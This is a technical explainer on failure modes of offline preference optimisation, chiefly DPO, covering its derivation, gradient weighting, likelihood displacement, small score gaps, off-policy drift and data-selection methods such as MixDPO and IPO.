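# Failure modes of offline preference optimisation: weak preference gaps, off-policy drift and dependence on data quality

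## How a model is trained on a fixed set of preference pairs

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons collected in advance. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). Training makes the model favour the chosen responses over the rejected ones, and the pairs do not change during training. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed as a replacement for a longer procedure that needed a second model and reinforcement learning.

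DPO takes little compute, and developers of open models still use it. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training (the training that follows a model's first pass over a large body of text), Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models whose recipes included DPO or a close relative. Most of DPO's characteristic failures come from what its loss function measures and leaves out, so the derivation is worth following in some detail.

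### Imitation, comparison and reward

A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, which researchers call a policy and write as π(y|x) for response y and prompt x. The product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability.

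Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change a policy. A developer supplies good responses, and training raises their log-probability so that the policy imitates them. This requires people or models that can write good responses. Preference pairs are useful in practice because judging which of two responses is better is often easier than writing a good one, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

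Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the standard way to use such judgements before DPO. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made RLHF well known. It reported that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In RLHF, developers first train a model by SFT. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to compare them, and use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. Finally, they generate new responses with the policy, score those with the reward model, and update the policy by reinforcement learning (usually with the PPO algorithm) so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

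Turning comparisons into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward r and makes the probability of a preference a function of the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. A reward difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability. Comparisons therefore measure only how much better one response is than the other, not how good either is in absolute terms, and DPO has the same limitation.

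During the reinforcement learning stage, developers also subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Without this penalty, a policy trained to maximise the reward model's score drifts into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapses onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response. Classic RLHF keeps four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

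### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already maximises, with π_ref for the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty:

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation of the average of

log [ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) ) ]

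The denominator is the reference model's probability, reweighted so that responses with a higher reward count for more. Summed over all responses it does not come to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one, and adds to the objective only a term that does not depend on the policy. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this reweighted distribution. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible policy is the reweighted distribution itself:

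π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward 0.5 higher, the best policy with β = 1 makes that response about 1.6 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response that the model could conceivably write. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it:

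r(x, y) = β · log [ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone and is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference of the two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels. The probability that people prefer one response to another is then a function of two policies' log-probabilities and nothing else. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training in place of the unknown optimal one and chose the loss that makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. For one pair it is

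loss = −log σ( β · log [ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − β · log [ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The difference between them is the implicit reward gap. Training uses no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts won about 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4, against 57% for PPO at its best setting.

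Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function has an equivalent of this form, so long as the reference model gives every response some probability. The theorem describes the optimum, but not how gradient descent moves towards it from a few thousand or a few hundred thousand pairs. Those pairs may also provide no information about many of the responses that the trained policy could give, which is the problem of coverage. The failures of DPO arise from this difference between the theoretical optimum and training on a finite dataset.

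### Reading the gradient

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. For one pair the gradient is

−β · σ(−gap) · [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

where "gap" is the implicit reward gap. The bracket gives the direction of the update: towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected. In front of it stands a weight between zero and one, σ(−gap). It is close to one when the policy, measured against the reference model, has moved towards the wrong response, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap grows in the right direction. Lambert glosses it as "how wrong" the model is. The weight matters a good deal in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method that raised one probability and lowered the other without it, the model degenerated on Reddit posts into repeating the word "when" dozens of times.

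The table shows the calculation with β = 0.1, the default in the original paper. The first two columns give the log-ratio for each response, which is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Implicit reward gap | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
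| −10 | −15 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

In the second row, the chosen response is about seven times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response is about one-twentieth as probable. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a gap of 0.5. These large changes in probability lower the loss by less than a third and the weight by about a quarter. For the weight to fall below 0.05, the gap has to reach about 3, which at this β means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's has to grow by a factor of about e^30.

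Every pair begins in the first row, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and both log-ratios are therefore zero. The loss starts at 0.69 and the weight at 0.5 whether one response is excellent and the other terrible, the two are nearly equal, or the label is wrong. The weight measures how far the policy has moved since the start, not how much better the chosen response is.

The weights of different pairs diverge later in training. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up each pair's weight as Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with preferences from GPT-4. After one pass through the data, the tenth of the pairs with the largest totals held about 12% of all the weight, barely more than an even share. After three passes, it held 52%. Pairs that the model learns quickly stop adding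 much weight, so most of the total comes from pairs that it is slow to learn. Some of these pairs are slow to learn because they teach something difficult, but others may be slow because their labels contradict the rest of the data, and the weight does not distinguish between the two.

### Why both probabilities can fall

The last row of the table has the same gap, loss and weight as the second, but its chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so subtracting 12 from both leaves it unchanged. Since the reference model is frozen, lowering the loss on a pair requires only that the chosen response's log-probability rise relative to the rejected one's, which can happen while both fall.

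DPO can make the chosen responses less likely as well as the rejected ones. In a small experiment, Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Between the first epoch (one pass through the data) and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, and that of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3. The gap between the two grew from 11.7 to 128.6, so the measure that DPO optimises improved greatly. A thousand passes over a hundred pairs is far more than anyone would use in practice, so the figures illustrate the direction of the effect better than its usual size.

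A single gradient step shows how this comes about. Write g_c for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_r for that of the rejected one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) works out the effect of one small step on the chosen response. In terms of its log-probability, with learning rate η and weight w, the change is approximately

η · β · w · ( ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r )

The first term in the brackets is how much the chosen response's own gradient raises its probability. The second is how much pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one, and it is large when the two gradients point the same way, because the same parameter changes then affect both responses. Suppose the gradients are parallel, with length 1 for the chosen response and 2 for the rejected one. The bracket is then 1 − 2 = −1, so the chosen response loses probability. The corresponding value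 for the rejected response is 2 − 4 = −2, so it loses twice as much, the gap widens and the loss falls. When the gradients are parallel, the chosen response loses probability only if the rejected response's gradient is longer.

Because the loss uses the logarithms of the probabilities, halving the rejected response's probability lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the chosen one's. The rejected response's probability can be halved indefinitely, whereas the chosen one's cannot rise above one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response can therefore come to dominate training, even when both probabilities move in the intended directions.

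A fall in the probability of chosen responses may not be a fault. *From r to Q* (2024) gives a reason to expect it. The log-ratio, averaged over responses that the reference model would write, equals minus a KL divergence, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Many developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so those responses are roughly what it would write, and their implicit rewards should decline on average. The fall is therefore not proof of a bug, but it can still be a practical problem. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose must go to other responses, and the DPO loss contains no term for those. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon likelihood displacement. Whether it does harm depends on which responses gain probability.

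### Three things called a small gap

Papers on preference data often warn against pairs with a small "gap" or "margin", and they mean at least three different things by it.

One is a small score gap, where an outside judge, such as a reward model or GPT-4, gives both responses similar scores. This gap depends only on the pair and the judge, so it does not change during training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small gap also means that the label is close to random. With a reward difference of 0.1, people would pick the better response only about 52% of the time. DPO normally receives one label per pair, which does not show how close the decision was. Its loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, so training widens that gap for a near-tie in the same way as for a clear win.

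The implicit reward gap depends on the policy's current state. It is zero for every pair at the start of training, and a small gap later means that the policy has not yet separated the two responses much further than the reference model did. If a policy were optimal for a given reward model, its implicit reward gap on each pair would equal the reward model's score gap. During training the two can differ widely, and recommendations based on them conflict. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe two rules for picking good training pairs. One is to choose pairs with large score gaps, because the preference is clear, and the other is to choose pairs with small implicit reward gaps, because the model still has something to learn. A pair on which both gaps are large is good data by the first rule and bad data by the second.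 A large score gap also does not guarantee a correct label, since they found a pair on which the reward model had favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 points while the policy's implicit rewards favoured the correct one by 5.5.

The remaining sense is similarity between the responses, either in their wording or in the model's internal representations of them. This affects training through the gradient, because where two responses share tokens, especially at the beginning, the shared tokens' contributions to the bracket largely cancel. If the responses are identical, the bracket is zero and the pair does not change the model, whatever its weight. In all five models that Sasaki and Sato examined, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in the difference between the two gradients were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for the gradient of SFT on the chosen response alone.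 Responses can have similar internal representations without similar wording, and Razin and colleagues base their account of likelihood displacement on similarity in these representations.

These quantities vary independently. If two solutions to a sum differ only in the final digit, their text is nearly identical, but any competent judge will score them very differently. Two good poems on the same subject may score the same even if they have no lines in common. Fixing one kind of small gap, for example by discarding pairs with close scores, can therefore leave the others unchanged.

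### Fixed responses and a moving policy

Offline training uses responses fixed in advance, while online training samples responses from the policy as it learns and has them judged. Standard DPO is offline and classic RLHF is online, but the loss function does not determine which is used. Xiao and colleagues survey several online and iterative versions of DPO, in which developers collect new pairs from the updated policy and train again.

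Preference data can also be classified by who wrote the responses. On-policy data comes from the current policy, and off-policy data comes from any other source, such as another model, a person, or an earlier version of the same model. This distinction is easily confused with the one between online and offline data, because online data is on-policy almost by definition, but offline data can be either. The pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues recommended begins by sampling both responses from the reference model. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so the responses are on-policy at the first step. They become off-policy as the policy changes, and this off-policy drift grows with every update.

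Most developers start with a model whose output is further from the preference data, because they want to reuse public datasets generated by other models. When the model that produced a dataset was not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses to bring its output closer to the data. This reduces the gap at the start of training but does not address any gap that develops later.

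DPO differs most from RLHF in how it penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. RLHF estimates the penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so the penalty rises if the policy starts to produce text that the reference model would find unlikely. DPO computes its log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. The two objectives are derived to have the same optimum, but during training a DPO policy can move probability onto text that appears in no pair, and no term in the loss directly penalises this. Lambert accepts that using a fixed dataset lowers the ceiling on performance, and regards DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

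The quality of the pairs also matters more without a separate reward model. A reward model trained on many comparisons can reduce the effect of some wrong labels before the policy is trained. Xiao and colleagues describe DPO as highly sensitive to noise because it fits the policy directly to the labels. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, divide data-quality problems into noise, disagreement between labellers, and pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart. The last category overlaps with the problem of small score gaps.

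Training on fixed pairs can fail in three ways. If the two responses in a pair are too alike or too close in quality, the update may carry little information about what is better, and may even lower the probability of the preferred response. If the fixed responses no longer resemble what the policy generates, training adjusts the probabilities of text the policy would rarely produce and provides little supervision of its actual output. If the responses or their labels are poor, training has no other information to correct them, so the quality of the dataset limits what training can achieve.

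## Pairs whose two responses score nearly the same

Close scores are common in preference data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in roughly half of UltraFeedback's about 61,000 pairs, the two responses differ by less than one point on a ten-point scale. Many developers discard such pairs because they suspect the labels are mostly noise. Pang and colleagues trained models on them with DPO to see the effect, then tried using them in a different way.

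### DPO on wide and narrow score gaps

They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap, drew 5,000 random pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each sample. The model had already undergone SFT on chat conversations. They evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each model's responses to 805 prompts with those from GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

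Every measure worsened as the score gap narrowed. The model trained on the widest gaps had the highest score on both win rates. Its training loss fell fastest, its implicit reward gaps grew largest, and it had the highest reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

Only the win rates are much use for judging the model's quality. If the labels on close pairs are nearly random, no policy can predict them well, so the loss stays high and the accuracy low even when training has extracted everything the pairs contain. But the win rates mix the effect of the gap with the effect of the chosen response's quality, because a pair can have a gap of eight points out of ten only if its chosen response is very good. In the examples that Pang and colleagues print, the chosen responses score 9 to 10 in the widest pairs and 7 to 8 in the narrowest. Separating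 the two effects takes a test that varies the gap while holding the chosen response's quality fixed.

A lower win rate may also mean that the model learned less, not that training damaged it. At the main experiments' batch size of 128, 5,000 pairs give only about 39 updates. Pang and colleagues also ran a more extreme test, with 2,000 pairs whose responses had identical scores. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses in each pair were good, and to 2.9% when both were poor. Mistral-7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. These changes are small and go in opposite directions for the two models, so they are weak evidence that close pairs do harm.

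### How a weak preference weakens the signal

Suppose that 55% of people prefer response A to response B, and that the dataset contains one person's verdict. Since every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, the first update pushes towards A with a strength of 0.5 if the label favours A, and towards B with the same strength if it favours B. The average push towards A, over the labels that people might give, is

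0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05

Individual pushes vary around this average with a standard deviation of almost 0.5, ten times the average. If 95% of people prefer A, the average push is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The table adds three quantities that follow from the same assumptions. The number of labels is how many independent labels are needed for the average push to reach twice its standard error, a rough criterion for telling a direction from noise. The lowest loss is the lowest average DPO loss any policy could reach on fresh labels, compared with a starting loss of 0.69.

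| Share preferring A | Average push | Standard deviation | Labels needed | Lowest possible loss | Implicit reward gap at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 396 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 12 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

*Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) formalises this argument for route planning with DPO. In that setting, a larger difference in cost between two routes makes ambiguous labels exponentially rarer and improves the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient's direction.

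Weak preferences can still be useful despite this noise. If 5,000 pairs all reflect a slight preference for concise answers, the errors largely cancel and the model can learn the preference reliably. But when the difference between the responses is peculiar to one pair, no other pairs can offset an error in its label, and the model learns one annotator's choice. The calculation also treats labels as independent. A judge model that makes the same mistake on many similar pairs introduces a bias that more data does not remove.

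Pang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the poor results. They suggest that small differences between nearly identical responses produce unstable gradients and cause likelihood displacement. They call this a "potential reason", and it remains a conjecture because they did not measure the gradients or the probabilities of the chosen responses.

Some of their other results fit this explanation badly. When they measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, the responses in close-scoring pairs tended to be less similar. They suspect a limitation of the embedding model, but their printed examples include both similar and dissimilar pairs. In one tie, the responses differ only in the choice between "into" and "to", while in another, a short answer about carob trees is paired with a request for clarification. They also tried four existing remedies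 for likelihood displacement, and all of them scored below plain DPO, with length-controlled win rates of 4.3% to 8.1% against 9.4%. Poor tuning could explain this, but the result does not support the idea that displacement was the main problem.

The evidence about exact ties is firmer and older. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) added tied pairs to ordinary DPO training for translation and summarisation, and task performance fell. Two modified losses avoided the fall by treating a tie as a third possible outcome. Under these losses, a tie is most probable when the two implicit rewards are equal, so training on a tied pair moves the gap between them towards zero instead of widening it. The resulting policies also stayed closer to the reference model. The paper measured the effect on performance but not on the stability of the gradient.

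### MixDPO: comparison for clear pairs, imitation for close ones

MixDPO, proposed by Pang and colleagues, trains on close pairs without comparing their responses. It sorts the dataset from the widest score gap to the narrowest, uses DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, then switches to SFT on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. The order follows curriculum learning, in which a model sees easy examples before hard ones.

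The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Arena-Hard is a benchmark that compares a model's responses to difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4. SelectiveDPO is an earlier method that also trains on pairs from easy to hard but discards the hardest ones.

| Training after SFT | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
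| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 1.0 | 6.5% | 25.5% | – |
| MixDPO, SFT below a gap of 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% | – |

MixDPO clearly beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but did worse on Arena-Hard, which contradicts the paper's claim of consistent improvement across benchmarks. On Mistral-7B, it beat DPO on both, though by only 0.2 points on Arena-Hard. Pang and colleagues say the SFT stage helps limit overlong answers, but MixDPO's raw win rate is still more than twice its length-controlled win rate, which suggests its answers remained long.

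Win rates reported by Pang and colleagues cannot be compared directly with those reported by the developers of SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Pang and colleagues downloaded their DPO baseline from the SimPO developers instead of training it themselves, and used GPT-4.1 to judge its responses, whereas the SimPO developers had used GPT-4. Results for a different model show how much the evaluation can matter. Pang and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% for the released DPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Huang and colleagues measured 23.3% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any preference training. MixDPO's advantage was therefore measured with one judge against a downloaded baseline, and its developers had compared several learning rates for their own method.

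In the lower rows of the table, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 moved about 11,000 more pairs from DPO to SFT, and the length-controlled win rate fell below that of plain DPO. Pairs half a point apart were therefore still better used for DPO. SFT appears to help only with pairs closer than that, and these may simply be ties. Every score that Pang and colleagues print is a whole or half number. If that holds throughout the dataset, any gap below 0.5 is zero, so at that threshold MixDPO applies SFT to exactly the pairs whose responses the judge scored equally.

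Another of their tests supports this reading. They swapped the hardest tenth of the data with the next hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and SFT on slightly easier ones. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%. Since both runs used the same data, the drop shows that it matters which pairs get which loss, but not whether DPO hurt or SFT helped on the hardest pairs. SFT was not a better use of the dataset as a whole, because training Llama-3-8B by SFT alone on all the chosen responses left it with a length-controlled win rate of 0.3%.

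### A loss with no stopping point

A near-tie also causes trouble later in training, because a single label doesn't show how far the policy should separate the two responses. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues traced this problem to how DPO turns preferences into rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between two responses is the log-odds that one is preferred, which is 0.2 at a probability of 55% and infinite at 100%. In a dataset with one label per pair, the chosen response wins every time, so the DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as the reward difference grows, and no finite difference minimises it.

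*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises the argument that doing without RLHF's reward model removes a source of regularisation, so DPO may converge on a policy that always gives the same answer. The KL penalty should prevent that, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that when preferences are nearly certain, DPO fits the data at the expense of the penalty. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the original demonstration used a synthetic bandit, a toy problem in which a policy chooses among fixed options.

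Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solved the equation for a single pair trained in isolation and found that the implicit reward gap grows with the logarithm of training time. By their formula, the gap passes 0.2, the right value for a 55% preference, in about 2% of the time it takes to reach 3. Growth then slows, and going from 3 to 6 takes about 17 times as long as going from 0 to 3.

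They also proved that DPO has a finite optimum if a fraction ε of the labels on equivalent comparisons is flipped, which limits the objection. The optimum is at an implicit reward gap of log((1 − ε)/ε). With 45% of labels flipped, this is 0.2, the gap that corresponds to a 55% preference. DPO can therefore learn the right gap when the model has to treat many similar pairs alike, but it overshoots when the model can memorise each pair separately. In their experiments, the observed gap was within 8% of the prediction, after they had fitted one parameter to training on clean data.

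Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). In place of the logarithm of the odds, IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed one, minus a KL penalty with strength τ. The corresponding loss for one pair is a squared error:

loss = ( log [ π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ] − log [ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] − 1/(2τ) )²

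The loss is lowest when the difference between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2τ). If the difference exceeds that value, the gradient reverses and training reduces it. Since τ plays the same role as β in DPO, the target implicit reward gap is τ × 1/(2τ) = 0.5.

IPO's target is finite, but it is the same for every pair. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a preference of about 62%, which is too high for a 55% preference and far too low for a 95% one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO because the uniform target amplifies the signal on pairs with a small true difference and suppresses it on clear ones. Repeated or equivalent labels also help with this. Xu and colleagues show that with 45% of labels flipped, IPO settles at a tenth of its usual target. *Preference as Reward* adds that IPO controls only the ratio between the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities,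 so both can still drift from the reference model.

IPO's theoretical advantage has not reliably produced better models. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 5.9% on Llama-3-8B, against 9.4% for DPO, and 5.5% on Mistral-7B, against 5.1% for DPO. Xu and colleagues tried bounding the gap with label smoothing, which treats every label as having a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is set to 5%, the optimal implicit reward gap is about 2.9. This optimum, too, is the same for near-ties and clear wins.

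*ξ-DPO* (2026) reports that training went wrong when the loss pushed too hard on pairs that the policy already separated. The method reduces the weight of pairs whose gap exceeds a threshold, with the gap computed from the policy's own probabilities rather than a judge's scores. On a Llama 3 dataset where these gaps were mostly small, raising the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 99.9th left nearly every pair at full weight. Performance dropped sharply and the model produced repetitive text. On a Mistral dataset with wide gaps, the higher threshold gave better results.

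### Choosing the pairs that a model finds hard

Discarding pairs with close scores is the obvious alternative to changing the loss, but it also changes the amount and kind of data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum score gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The share of pairs whose preferred response came from a stronger teacher model rose from about 30% to between 35% and 38%. A difference in performance between models trained with two such thresholds therefore cannot be attributed to the score gap alone.

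Some researchers recommend choosing pairs with small gaps in implicit reward. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used a DPO-trained Llama 3 model to select pairs. They computed each pair's implicit reward gap under this model, relative to the model's own SFT version, and kept the 10% with the smallest gaps. They then used DPO to train another model, an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, on the selected pairs. The table shows the trained model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

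| Dataset | Smallest 10% of implicit reward gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points, and roughly matched or exceeded the full dataset. But the random tenth also came within 1.3 points of the full dataset on every dataset and beat it on Skywork. Random sampling would therefore have achieved much of the same reduction in data.

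Qi and colleagues attribute the benefit to the weight in DPO's gradient, which for a pair already ranked correctly is largest when the implicit reward gap is near zero. This is true of the model that selected the pairs, but they trained a different model, which started with the same weight on every pair. A larger initial gradient weight therefore cannot explain why the selected pairs worked better.

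Their ranking also uses the signed value of the gap, so the top pairs are those on which the selector most strongly favours the rejected response, not near-ties. If the selector disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels in a dataset, the selected tenth consists entirely of disagreements. These pairs may contain something the selector failed to learn, or their labels may be wrong. The experiment shows that pairs a DPO model gets wrong can be good training data, but not that pairs with evenly matched responses are.

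Huang and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of gap. Their evidence that the two selection rules conflict consists of two pairs from one dataset, which establishes that conflicts occur, though not how often. Their measure, called alignment potential, is

score gap − implicit reward gap

with both gaps taken as absolute values. It is high when a reward model sees a large difference between the responses and the language model does not yet separate them. It is low for a near-tie, and also for a clear win that the model has already learned. DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, so Huang and colleagues used SimPO's version, which is β times the response's average log-probability per token and involves no reference model.

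The absolute values guard against wrong labels. When the reward model favours a wrong answer and the policy favours the right one, a signed difference adds the two gaps. On their mislabelled example this would give a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and training would prioritise the mislabelled pair. With absolute values the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. The ranking that Qi and colleagues use would favour mislabelled pairs of this kind. GPT-4 agreed with the labels noticeably more often on pairs chosen with the absolute values than on pairs chosen without them.

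Huang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, mostly with SimPO, on the 40% of pairs that each measure ranked highest. Selecting by either gap alone improved on the starting model, and alignment potential gave the best results. Compared with a random 40%, it raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points on one model and 6.2 on the other, and the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. They also prove that training on the pairs furthest from their target gap needs less than half as many steps as random sampling. But the proof assumes that the learner has the exact probability of each preference, so it does not apply to near-ties with a single label.

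The benefit also depended on the loss. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues started with pairs built on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then added 10,000 more pairs from different sources. With SimPO, adding pairs selected by alignment potential from newly generated prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 43.8%, compared with 35.8% for adding unselected pairs built on more UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, the rates were 42.8% and 42.7%, respectively.

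## Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

Pang and colleagues suspected that likelihood displacement explained their weak results on close pairs, but they did not measure it. Razin and colleagues had already measured it in about the smallest setting possible, with one prompt, one preference pair and single-token answers. An experiment this small rules out most other explanations for the effect.

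### One prompt and one-token answers

Razin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts about the belief that the ends justify the means. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset in which each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. They first trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with one pass of SFT to give one-token answers, such as "No" or "Never" to statements that fit this belief and "Yes" or "Sure" to the others. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single pair for a randomly chosen prompt, with β at 0.1. They made ten such runs for each pair and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so unstable training cannot explain the falls.

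The table's third column gives the largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The fourth column compares that probability at the last step with its value at the start of training. The last column lists tokens that differ in meaning from the chosen one and had some of the largest probability increases at some point in training.

| Model | Preference | Largest drop | Net change after 100 steps | Gainers with a different meaning |
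|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | little or no gain | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | little or no gain | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 | Maybe, No, Never |

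The drops range from 0.21 to 0.96, but a drop is not harmful in itself. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. When models were trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the gains went to variants such as "yes" or "Yes" with a leading space, which the models treat as separate tokens. When the two answers had similar meanings, some of the gains went to the opposite answer. In OLMo-1B's training to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight usable runs.

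The result is less alarming over the full 100 steps. By step 25, "no" and "No" with a leading space had together gained 0.99 in probability in OLMo-1B. That left almost nothing for "Yes", so the model was again giving a negative answer. In four of the six rows, the chosen token ended well above its starting probability. Under Razin and colleagues' formal definition, which compares the model before and after training, those four rows show no displacement over the whole run.

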